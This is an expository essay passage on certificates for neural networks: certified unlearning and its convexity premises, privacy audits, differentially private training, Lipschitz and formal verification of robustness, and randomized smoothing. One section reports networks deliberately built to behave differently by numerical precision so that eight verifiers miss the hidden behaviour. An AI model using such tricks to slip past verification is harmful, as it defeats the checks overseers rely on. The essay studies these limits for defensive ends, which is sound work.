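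The firm cannot determine ε from low scores for one attack. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, designed an audit that produces a lower limit on ε. They set aside 4,500 images from CIFAR-100. In each run, they added a random half of these to the training data, trained the network, and then used the unlearning algorithm to delete that half. The auditor knew the starting weights and the order in which training used the data, but saw only the final network. It picked 3,000 of the images and guessed whether each had been deleted or never used in training. After perfect deletion, it would get about 1,500 right. The further it gets above that, the larger ε must be.

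One of the algorithms they audited takes a Newton-style step and then adds noise, and they describe its certificate as proved for convex losses. On their non-convex network, the audit gave a lower bound on ε of 142.5, with 95% confidence. The lower bound for plain fine-tuning, which has no certificate, was 81.5, so by this measure the certified algorithm leaked more.

This is the best direct evidence that the false premise matters in practice and not only in examples with one weight. But the guarantee covers the whole deleted set, 2,250 images in each run, so if the leak were spread evenly, each image would account for only about 0.06. The audit refutes a small ε for a mass deletion, but it is much weaker evidence about a firm that deletes 20 pictures for one customer. The result also depended on the data. When the deleted images came mostly from different classes than the remaining ones,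 the limit fell to 10, and on a model trained on Shakespeare's text it was 4.2, below the 16.1 for fine-tuning.

The audit is also limited to δ = 0, while the Gaussian recipe always needs a positive δ. For a claim like ε = 1 with δ = 1 in 10,000, I don't expect this mismatch to undermine the audit's evidence against the certificate, since such rare exceptions can't explain good guesses in run after run.

 

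Methods whose proofs do not need convexity did much better. The audit found almost no leak from Mu and Klabjan's method, or from one by Koloskova and colleagues that makes no assumption about the loss. For the Koloskova method, this held even when the noise was so weak that the certified ε was 100,000. Either the method is far safer than its proof shows, or the audit is missing leaks. To find out, Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited two convex problems, where theory and practice should agree more closely. For a certified ε of 100, they obtained lower limits on ε of about 2.3 and 10.2. The gap was smaller but still large, so passing the audit is only weak support for a certificate.

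Other audits look at harms that Anna's certificate does not cover. Gu, He and Chen (2025), in *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, found that most approximate methods failed to protect both the deleted records and the retained ones. Deleting Anna's pictures could therefore expose another customer's. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 187 works, tested whether forgotten knowledge comes back when someone changes the weights slightly. After such a change, the networks produced by every method they tried except fine-tuning differed markedly from a retrained one. They also prove a limit on how much anyone can recover this way, and the limit applies to any model that is statistically close to one that never learned the data. An unlearning certificate would establish that closeness only if its premises held.

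### When noise stops hiding the past

Some unlearning methods add noise during training instead of once at the end. Each noisy step on the remaining data is meant to further blur the deleted data's influence. Results from private training suggest that this effect also depends on convexity.

DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for private training, clips each example's gradient and adds noise at every step. The usual privacy calculation holds for any loss, but it assumes that an attacker sees the weights after every step. In practice, the attacker usually sees only the final weights, which ought to reveal less. Researchers have proved this for smooth convex losses, obtaining a smaller ε for the same noise.

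Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, proved that no such reduction in leakage holds for losses in general, by constructing a non-convex loss for which the final weights leak as much as all the intermediate ones together. The two-valley loss illustrates how this can happen. Suppose Anna's pictures push the weight over the hump early in training. With a convex loss, later steps would pull the weight back towards the same minimum, and the noise would gradually mask the remaining difference. With two valleys, the weight stays in the valley it entered, so the final model still shows the effect of the push.

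A worst-case loss may not resemble a real one. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024), written in parallel, reaches a more qualified conclusion. If batches are large relative to the noise, hiding the intermediate weights gives no extra privacy. If batches are small, hiding the weights may give some, but the leak from an example levels off above zero as training continues. In the convex case, the leak falls toward zero in proportion to 1/√T over T further steps.

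Non-convexity is less damaging here than in the Newton recipe. A firm that had claimed the smaller ε would have to withdraw it, but it could still state the larger ε from the usual calculation, whose proof still holds.

### Comparing paths instead of minima

Mu and Klabjan avoid the problem of the two valleys by not referring to a minimum. In their method, a firm trains for T steps and saves the weights from K steps before the end. When Anna asks for deletion, the firm goes back to the saved weights, trains for K steps without her pictures, and adds Gaussian noise. The proof compares this with retraining *from the same starting weights*.

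Until the saved point, the two runs differ only because one of them used Anna's pictures. If each example's gradient is at most G long and the loss is smooth with constant L, each step can push the runs only a little further apart. After the saved point, both runs follow the same loss, and each step of size η can stretch the existing gap by a factor of at most 1 + ηL. The final distance is therefore at most

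Δ = (2mG/Ln) · [(1 + ηLn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1] · (1 + ηL)^K,

and the noise follows from the same formula as before. Going all the way back to the start makes Δ zero, since the firm is then simply retraining. The theorem holds for the two-valley loss too. If training starts at 0 and the runs part at once, the exponential factors grow until the bound covers the gap.

The proof no longer needs convexity, but it does need L, G, a fixed step size and gradients computed from the whole dataset at every step. To meet some of these requirements, Mu and Klabjan replaced the usual kinked activation functions in their networks with smooth ones and left out batch normalization. Computing gradients from the whole dataset would have been too slow, so they used large batches instead.

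They estimated the constants by sampling. For L, they perturbed the trained weights 100 times and took the largest ratio they found. The formula in their appendix inverts this ratio, which may be a misprint. For G, they took the largest norm of any batch's average gradient during training. Both methods can miss the worst case. In a batch of 2,048, a single example with a gradient of norm 100 adds at most 0.05 to the norm of the average, but the theorem requires a bound that covers that example.

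An error in L would greatly change the required noise, because L is in the base of an exponential. The network for hospital stays trained for about 3,600 steps of size 0.01, with L estimated at 0.21, G at 0.59, and 1% of the data to delete. If the firm goes back to the halfway point of training, Δ is about 98, and achieving ε = 1 with δ = 1 in 10,000 requires adding noise with a standard deviation of about 430 to every weight. If the true L were twice the estimate, the required noise would be almost 900 times larger.

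No network would work with either amount of noise. Mu and Klabjan used a standard deviation of 0.01 in their main comparisons. They say that their networks, and those of the other certified methods they tested, were useful only at very high values of ε, where ε represents only "a relative calibration of privacy". Their experiments still give some reason to use the method, but the evidence comes from an attack, and the certificate adds little to it. On the celebrity photographs, going back 37% of the way reduced the AUC of an attack that compares the network before and after deletion to 0.68, compared with 0.85 for the Newton-based method and 0.81 for retraining without noise.

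*On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) improves the Newton recipe by using the Hessian to set how much noise to add in each direction, but its worked example is still a linear model with a convex penalty. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) allows negative curvature. It assumes that the curvature stays between two finite limits at all weights reached during training and deletion, and that there is a minimizer within a fixed distance of the starting weights. Theory supports the second assumption for sufficiently wide networks, though a given network may not be wide enough. The paper calls the curvature assumption mild because the limits only have to be finite. Finite limits are enough to prove that some ε exists, but the firm would need to know the limits to state a value of ε in a letter.

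*A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* replaces the single Newton step with a series of short ones, each confined to a region where the quadratic approximation should be reliable. It needs a Lipschitz constant only within each region, and estimates it from the curvature at particular points. The method then bounds the size of the final gradient. If the loss is strongly convex, a small gradient means the weights are close to the retrained ones. But on the two-valley loss, the short steps would settle at −0.987, where the gradient is zero but the retrained weight is 2 away.

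## Whether a proof about a network holds for the deployed system

The non-convex loss that undermines Anna's certificate does not prevent a certificate of robustness. After training, the network is a fixed function from inputs to scores, and anyone who knows its weights can try to prove things about that function, regardless of how it was trained. Many such proofs are correct, and their mathematical premises hold for deep networks. It is less certain that the proofs establish enough to be useful, or that they describe what the deployed machine does.

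### Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant

Suppose the carmaker's sign reader gives "stop" a score of 9 and the closest rival a score of 4, so the margin is 5. If the margin changes by at most K for each unit of change in the image, then an image at distance r still has a margin of at least 5 − Kr. The answer can't change while r is below 5/K. In general,

certified radius = margin / K,

where K is a Lipschitz constant for the margin.

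One run of the network gives the margin, but finding K takes more work. A network is a chain of layers, and its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020, *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*). For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the norm of the matrix, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Many common activation functions, including max(0, x), have a constant of 1, so they don't increase the product.

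If the sign reader has ten layers of norm 3, the last of which computes the margin, the product of the norms is 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The certified radius is then 5/59,049, or about 0.00008. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, the smallest possible change to a digital image is one grey level in one pixel, which is 1/255, or about 0.004. That is 46 times the certified radius, so the certificate is correct but covers no image except the original.

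The product is often much too high, because the direction that one layer stretches most is often not the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer turns (x, y) into (3x, y/3) and the next turns (x, y) into (x/3, 3y). Each has norm 3, so the product is 9, but together they give back the original (x, y), so the true constant is 1. Ten layers that alternate like this have a product of 59,049 and a true constant of 1. Kim and colleagues cite a proof that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for fully connected and convolutional networks, so no known method is fast for all of them.

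Still, setting K too high only makes the radius smaller than it could have been. A guess that is too low, like the carmaker's 1 instead of 40, is riskier because the certificate then covers changes that may well alter the network's answer.

### Layers without a constant

Kim and colleagues prove that the standard self-attention layer has no Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be of any size. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain such layers. In a self-attention layer, each token's new value is a weighted average over all the tokens. The weights depend on how the tokens relate to each other, which the standard version measures with dot products.

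An example with three tokens, the numbers 0, s and −s, shows why. For the first token, the layer computes a weighted average of all three, with each token's weight proportional to e raised to the product of that token and the first. Since the first token is 0, all three weights are equal and the average is 0. If the first token rises slightly, weight moves from −s to s, and the average rises at a rate equal to the variance of the tokens plus 1/3. This rate is 67 when s is 10 and 6,667 when s is 100. Since s can be arbitrarily large, the rate has no upper limit, and any global constant an engineer entered for such a layer would be false.

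The problem goes away if the inputs are bounded, as pixel values are, although the constant then depends on the bounds. A certificate for one image needs only a local constant, which holds for all images within some distance R of the original. The certified radius is then the smaller of R and the margin divided by the local constant. Increasing R allows a larger radius but may also increase the constant, so it is worth trying several values.

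Local constants can still be high. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that the known bounds for dot-product attention grow with the length of the sequence and the size of the inputs, which is a problem for certifying models that read long documents. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) analyses the local constants of separate attention blocks. To cover a whole transformer, a developer still has to combine the constants of many blocks, and multiplying them loses precision, as it did for the sign reader.

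### Exact verification and safe approximations

A Lipschitz constant summarises a network's behaviour in one number. Formal verifiers are usually more precise because they follow a particular set of inputs through the network. Suppose x is a change in brightness between −1 and 1, and a network with two neurons computes

margin = 0.6 + max(0, 2x) − max(0, x).

The verifier has to show that the margin stays positive for every x in this range.

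1. *Intervals.* The simplest method works out the range of each neuron separately. The first neuron's output is between 0 and 2, and the second's is between 0 and 1. If the first were 0 while the second was 1, the margin would be −0.4, so this method can't prove the property. In fact this combination never occurs, because the second neuron outputs 1 only when x = 1, and the first then outputs 2.
2. *Convex relaxation.* A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. The graph of max(0, x) never rises above the straight line from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 1, so the second neuron's output is at most (x + 1)/2. The margin is therefore at least 0.6 + max(0, 2x) − (x + 1)/2. This is lowest at x = 0, where it is 0.1, so the property holds.
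3. *Exact verification.* An exact method splits the range at the point where the neurons switch on. When x is negative, both neurons output 0 and the margin is 0.6. When x is positive, the margin is 0.6 + x. The true minimum is 0.6.

Replacing the 0.6 in the formula with other values shows how the methods differ.

| Constant in the formula | Lower limit from intervals | Lower limit from relaxation | True minimum |
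|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| −0.1 | −1.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

In the second row, the network is robust, but only the exact method can prove it. In the third row, the network is not robust, and none of the methods certifies it. Neither approximation can give a limit above the true minimum, so a positive limit proves that the network is robust. A negative limit from either approximation doesn't show whether the network is robust.

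Convexity therefore plays a very different role here than in Anna's certificate. A sound relaxation replaces the network with a convex region that provably contains every output the network can produce, so it makes the answer looser but never wrong. Anna's firm treated its loss as convex without showing that the result would err on the safe side, and in the example with two valleys it did not. *Certified defences hurt generalisation* criticises convex approximations as "inherently loose". That is a good reason to doubt that they will certify much, but it doesn't undermine the certificates they do produce.

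Exact methods avoid the looseness but can take an extremely long time. Each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. The best verifiers therefore start with a relaxation, split the problem only where the relaxation fails, and try again on each part.

### What verifiers can handle

Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how 13 tools did on the main track's 3,373 problems. For each problem, a tool had to prove that a network has a certain property for every input in a given set, or find a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the problems, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. Its results varied widely between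 kinds of network.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

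Verifiers once took from seconds to days on the collision-avoidance problems, and some runs never finished. The best three tools now solve all 186 with a time limit of about two minutes per problem.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has more than 1,800 times as many as the transformers, but some of its problems involve changing only a single pixel, which leaves most neurons in the same state. For the transformers, every pixel could change by one grey level. The transformer benchmark also excluded the easiest problems and those with known counterexamples, so the winner's 62% success rate was on hard problems. But the transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 100,000 times as large.

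Verification tools can fail to solve problems even for networks trained to be easy to verify. For one benchmark, Kaulen ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. About 5% of the problems remained unsolved, and the share was 14% for one of the classifiers.

A verifier is also a program that may have bugs. The organisers count a false proof as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proving all 200 transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. It may be right, but the benchmark's designers warn that, with most known counterexamples removed, the benchmark "may not be able to reflect soundness issues in verifiers". On other benchmarks, the organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers for being incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

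Mistakes are easier to catch on other benchmarks, because their designers hid counterexamples in the problems or built networks for which they already knew the answer. Across the main track, eight of the 13 tools were penalised for at least one answer, and α,β-CROWN was penalised for exactly one. Not all of these answers were false proofs. Most of the penalties went to a new tool, Agate, whose developer blames a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples.

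The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems without a penalty. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. This is impressive, but few people would want to base a safety case on a large program written so quickly just because it did well in a competition. The organisers would eventually like every tool to output a proof that another program can check, so that buyers don't have to trust the verifier.

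### The function the machine computes

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but real computers round. A machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so it gets 0 if it calculates 1,000 + 4 − 1,000 from left to right, but 4 if it subtracts first. Real machines keep many more digits, but a neuron may add up thousands of numbers, and the order can depend on the chip, the software and how many images the machine processes at once. The same network can therefore give slightly different scores on two machines.

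Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to show that two verifiers were unsound, and found an efficient way to produce cases where the verifiers' proofs failed. Many later verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations. But *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that these precautions only ensure that the proof is right about the ideal network. The deployed network may still behave differently. Running the verifier at higher precision doesn't help, because it only describes the ideal network more exactly.

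Szász and colleagues altered a digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on the machine running it. It classified 98.11% of test digits correctly at one numerical precision and only 0.11% at another. They tested eight well-known verifiers on several networks of this kind. All eight missed the hidden behaviour that depended on precision. They also missed the hardest version of the behaviour that depended on the order of addition, although no machine in the study triggered that version.

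These networks were deliberately built to mislead, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything like them. In an honestly trained network, rounding usually changes the scores very little, so a proof that the margin never falls below 0.1 will almost certainly hold on the real machine, while a proof that it never falls below 0.0000001 may not. Zac Hatfield-Dodds holds that proofs about exact numbers are irrelevant to the network that runs. That view therefore seems too strong for a carmaker that trained its own sign reader, but it is much more convincing for one that downloaded the network from a stranger.

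The organisers of VNN-COMP have the same difficulty when they check counterexamples. In earlier years, they accepted counterexamples that met the conditions to within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input must meet the conditions exactly, and the organisers compute the network's output with one fixed version of the software. If the output misses its conditions by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't discredit another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that these rules make borderline results reproducible but don't make them valid on every machine.

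A developer could solve the problem by fixing the precision, the rounding and the order of every addition in the deployed system, and having the verifier follow the same steps. Szász and colleagues expect any verifier that is sound in practice to need strong assumptions of this kind. The certificate would then apply to only one combination of hardware and software, so the carmaker would have to check it again after replacing a chip or updating a library.

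### Certified wrong answers

Even if the machine computes exactly the function in the proof, its answer may be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, stress that a certificate gives the distance within which the answer stays the same, whether or not that answer is right. If the sign reader mistakes a dirty stop sign for a speed limit, the wrong answer may have a large certified radius. In the extreme case, a scanner that reports "no tumour" with the same margin for every image has a Lipschitz constant of 0, so its certified radius is infinite.

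Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate can't tell an operator whether someone has tampered with an image, because a tampered image can have one too. The theorem only covers whether the network's answer changes, so researchers who also want to measure correctness report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly within a given radius. One CIFAR-10 classifier used in VNN-COMP has an ordinary accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to two grey levels. The scanner that never reports a tumour would have a certified accuracy of zero on patients who have one. But computing certified accuracy requires the correct labels, which a car doesn't have when it reads a new sign.

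The certificate is also more useful to the operator than the objection suggests, because it rules out a small attack as the cause of an error. Suppose the car receives an image with a certified radius of 0.5. Every image within that distance gets the same answer, including the original if an attacker changed it by less than 0.5. If that answer is wrong, the network would have been wrong about the original too. A larger attack or an ordinary mistake could still have caused the error.

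Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee works against an attacker who stays within the radius, but real attackers don't have to. How distance is measured also matters. A colour image at VGG16's input size contains 150,528 numbers. If the radius of 0.5 is a straight-line distance, an attacker who changes all the numbers equally can leave the certified region by changing each by a third of a grey level, which nobody would notice. Rotating a sign by a few degrees changes many pixels by far more, so certificates of this kind are unlikely to cover it.

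Certificates may even help an attacker rule out places to search. Cullen and colleagues would therefore show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They also argue that an operator can learn something reliable only when a certificate is missing. A carmaker could have the car slow down whenever it can't certify its reading of a sign, though it would also slow down for many signs it had read correctly.

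### Where verified software failed

A sign reader is only one part of a car, and a proof about it depends on what the other parts do. Conventional software offers some evidence of how often such dependencies cause trouble. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems in which several servers work together so that the service survives if one crashes. All three had computer-checked proofs, but the study found 16 bugs.

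| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and the disk | 11 | A server deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the proof program crashed, another tool overlooked the error message and reported that incorrect programs had passed |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification did not require that the system carry out each request only once |
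| Protocols that the proofs covered | 0 | |

The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs, and specifically checked the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate. Such protocols are notoriously hard to implement. In a year of bug reports for four unverified systems, the researchers found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. Still, the result suggests that the proofs prevented the kind of bug they addressed.

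Most of the 16 bugs came from false premises about the system's surroundings. The developers of one server assumed that it would receive each request in one piece, and it crashed when a request arrived in parts. The developers of another system assumed that the network would never lose or repeat a message, but the system sent its messages by a method that allows both. The specification bug in the table appeared when the researchers changed seven lines of code to disable the system's protection against repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. The system's developers did not consider this a bug, because they interpreted the property they had proved in a different way.

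The faulty connecting code and tools typically made up a few hundred lines, a tiny part of everything the proofs relied on, so these premises are fairly easy to test. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests that imitate lost messages, interrupted disk writes and similar faults, and these tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

The three systems were research prototypes, and none of them contained a neural network. But a verified sign reader also depends on connecting code. Its proof may assume that each pixel lists red before green and blue. If the camera's software lists blue first, the network receives images with the wrong colours, which the proof does not cover. Further work on the proof would never reveal the mistake, but checking a few photographs of known signs would probably reveal it in minutes.

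### Small changes and harmless behaviour

People can easily write down that a server should carry out each request only once, but what they want from most AI systems is much harder to write down. Robustness has a formal definition, but it is only a substitute for what a carmaker wants, which is a car that reads signs correctly in traffic.

Sometimes a proof covers only very small changes to the network's input. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether an indoor robot still recognises an object after its camera moves slightly. The winner proved 93 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples to 6. The benchmark's designers give a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees as examples of the movements it covers, but a robot's camera will shake more than that whenever the robot moves.

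Specifications are better when a network has a few inputs with a clear physical meaning. The collision-avoidance networks have five, which describe the state of the aircraft. An engineer can define every situation in which another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, and require that the network never report that all is clear in any of them. This rule doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will not collide, but a pilot would recognise it as important.

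Text has no such convenient inputs. In Ladner and colleagues, the designers of a text benchmark describe how they tried to get around this. They were concerned about chatbots that give harmful medical advice or do not admit to being machines, so they took sentences from two collections on these subjects and produced variants with typing errors, changed words and different phrasing. A language model converted each variant into 30 numbers, and the designers drew the smallest box around all the variants of a sentence. Verifiers then had to prove or refute that a small classifier gives every point in the box the sentence's correct label. The winner solved all 1,080 problems, proving the property for 418 boxes and refuting it for 662.

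Even the 418 proofs give little assurance about harm. Many points in a box correspond to no sentence, and a new phrasing of the same question may fall outside the box. The proofs do not cover the language model that produced the numbers. The classifier also only labels messages, so it could at best serve as a filter for a chatbot, and the proofs do not limit what the chatbot writes.

To prove that the chatbot itself is harmless, someone would first have to define which answers are harmful. No rule about the text alone can do this, because the same answer about the dangerous dose of a common painkiller is useful to a nurse and may be deadly to someone who is suicidal. A list of forbidden phrases would withhold the answer from the nurse and miss other wordings of the same information. A second network could classify each answer, but a proof would then show only that the classifier accepts the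 chatbot's answers, including any harmful ones it mistakes for harmless.

According to the benchmark's designers, researchers who verify language systems had not agreed on common test problems. There is also no agreed formal definition of harmless behaviour, and making verifiers faster would not provide one.

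## Making the premises true, and the price

Many of the premises that fail for deep networks are precise enough to enforce, unlike harmless behaviour, which must be defined first. Clipping gradients, for example, limits how much any single picture can influence a network's weights, and the limit holds because the firm's own program enforces it.

Several of the best certificates for deep networks make their premises true by replacing an unknown property of the network with an operation that guarantees a known limit.

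| What nobody knows about the network | What the engineer does instead |
|---|---|
| How much one example can change the weights | Clips each example's gradient and adds noise throughout training |
| How far the network is from a retrained one | Clips the weights, then fine-tunes with clipped gradients and noise |
| How sharply its answer changes with the input | Takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input |
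| How much its layers magnify a change | Forces every layer to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 |

The proofs then need few or no facts about the network, but the engineer gives up some accuracy, computing time or freedom in designing it.

### Noise throughout training

Differentially private training repeats the following steps.

1. Draw a random batch and compute each example's gradient separately.
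2. Shrink every gradient longer than C to length C.
3. Add up the gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC to every coordinate, and use the average to update the weights.

Leaving out one example changes the sum by at most C, and the noise partly hides a change of that size. The developer then adds up the possible leak over all the steps. This calculation doesn't require convexity, because it doesn't depend on where the steps lead.

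*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model with 1 billion parameters, at that time the largest model with public weights trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for any sequence of 1,024 tokens. Under this guarantee, an attacker who starts with even odds on whether a sequence was in the training data can guess right at most 88% of the time.

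The noise multiplier z was only about 0.61, so in any one direction the noise was smaller than the most a single sequence could contribute. That was enough because each sequence took part in only about four of the 100,000 steps, chosen at random. But the noise affected a billion weights at once, and its total length was about 19,000 times that of the longest clipped gradient. Each batch had to contain about 518,000 sequences for the patterns that many sequences share to stand out. Training processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats.

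| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Gemma 3 also has a newer design, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. But Sinha and colleagues estimate that privately trained models are about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. They also tested whether the private model would repeat its training data, by giving it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages. It never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Every other Gemma model they tested sometimes did.

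Private training is especially bad for learning facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with no training data from after 2020, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. Of these, 124 covered AI products and related subjects, most of which could not have appeared in GPT-J's original training data. The researchers then had the model write articles on these subjects and used an automated checker to compare its claims with Wikipedia. On average, the checker found support for 37.7% of the claims after ordinary fine-tuning, 31.6% after private fine-tuning with ε = 8, and 32.9% with no fine-tuning. The private version had apparently learned nothing about these subjects. Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise added during private training flattens the model's predictions, which makes wrong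 words more likely.

This drawback is hard to avoid because a limit on each sequence's influence applies equally to Anna's home address and to a useful fact that appears in only one article. Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to recur several times before a privately trained model learned it at all.

If Anna's firm had trained its network privately, it could have left the network unchanged when she asked for deletion, because the guarantee already compares it with one trained without her data. But the guarantee covers one picture, and the standard conversion to 20 pictures multiplies ε by 20. To promise Anna ε = 1, the firm would have needed ε = 0.05 for each picture, which requires far more noise.

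### Noise after a request

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, add noise only when somebody asks for deletion. The firm can train its network however it likes. After a request, it shrinks the whole list of weights, treated as one vector, to a length of at most C₀. It then fine-tunes on the remaining data for T steps of size γ, clipping the gradient to length C₁ and adding Gaussian noise to every weight at each step. The result has an (ε, δ) guarantee if the noise has variance

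σ² = [9 ln(1/δ) / (ε²T)] · (C₀ + C₁γT)².

After the first clipping, the original network and a retrained one are at most 2C₀ apart, and each later step can push them at most 2C₁γ further apart. The noise then hides part of this gap at every step.

Suppose C₀ = 1, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and C₁γ = 0.001. Using more steps means adding less noise at each one, but it lets the networks drift further apart. The best compromise is T = C₀/(C₁γ), or 1,000 steps, which gives a σ of about 0.64. A firm that clipped the weights and added all the noise at once would need a standard deviation of (C₀/ε)√(8 ln(1.25/δ)), or about 9.7.

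Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, so 1,000 additions of 0.64 come to about 20 in total, twice as much as the single addition. The advantage of adding noise in steps is that training can repair some of the damage between additions.

Koloskova and colleagues tested the method by deleting a random tenth of CIFAR-10 from a network with 20,000 parameters. They set ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ and counted how many epochs (passes through the data) the network then needed to reach a given accuracy.

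| Target accuracy | Retraining from scratch | Noise added once | Noisy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

The noisy steps badly damaged the network at first. In one run shown in detail, accuracy fell to almost zero over 30 noisy steps. Fine-tuning without noise then restored it, and within about one epoch the network had overtaken one being retrained from scratch. The researchers think useful information from the original training survived the noise.

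The guarantee leaves little room for this. The only fact the proof uses about the original network is that its clipped weights have a length of at most C₀. The same guarantee therefore holds between the trained network and any other starting point within that limit, including one with every weight set to zero. If the trained network almost always reaches 40% accuracy within 10 epochs, a network that starts from zero and goes through the same procedure must do so at least 37% of the time. In the detailed run, a penalty on large weights also halved every weight at each step, which shrank the original values to about a billionth of their size. Much of the speed-up may therefore come from a good random starting point. The proof uses too little about the network to distinguish between what the network learned from Anna and what it learned from everybody else, so the noise has to hide both.

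Larger networks make this worse. With a million weights, noise of 0.64 per weight has a total length of 640, while the clipped network has a length of 1. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be hard to scale for this reason. In a more realistic test, they kept most of a network pretrained on public images, and trained and unlearned only three new layers at the end. Unlearning took 32 epochs to reach 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 34 for retraining those layers from scratch. Private training did much worse, never exceeding 20% even with ε = 50.

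Retraining gives ε = 0 and needs no clipping, noise or constants, so a firm would have little reason to accept ε = 1 to save two epochs out of 34. When retraining takes weeks, a saving of a quarter matters more. A firm that gets 100 requests a month could instead collect them and retrain once, which would cut the computation per request by 99%, but Anna's pictures would continue to influence the network for up to a month, plus the time it takes to retrain.

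### Voting over noisy copies

For robustness, the unknown property is how sensitive the network's answer is to changes in its input. Randomized smoothing removes the need to know this by certifying a different classifier. The carmaker's program makes many copies of a camera image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the network on each copy and reports the most common answer. The certificate covers this vote and not the network's answer to the original image, but that is no drawback if the car acts on the vote.

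The certified radius follows in four steps.

1. Let p be the probability that the network reads a noisy copy as "stop". If an attacker shifts the image by a distance r, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it.
2. The carmaker doesn't know which noisy images the network reads as "stop", so it assumes the worst case. How much the shift changes an image's probability depends only on where the image lies along the direction of the attack. In the worst case, therefore, a flat boundary at right angles to that direction separates the "stop" images from the rest, and the attacker is moving straight towards it.
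3. For the probability of "stop" to be p, this boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the original image. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.
4. "Stop" keeps more than half of the votes until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary. Therefore

certified radius = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 if p is 0.9 and 1.16 if p is 0.99. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows that this formula for the radius is another form of the rule that divides the margin by the Lipschitz constant. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the probability of "stop" gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ for any network, including transformers whose attention layers have no Lipschitz constant.

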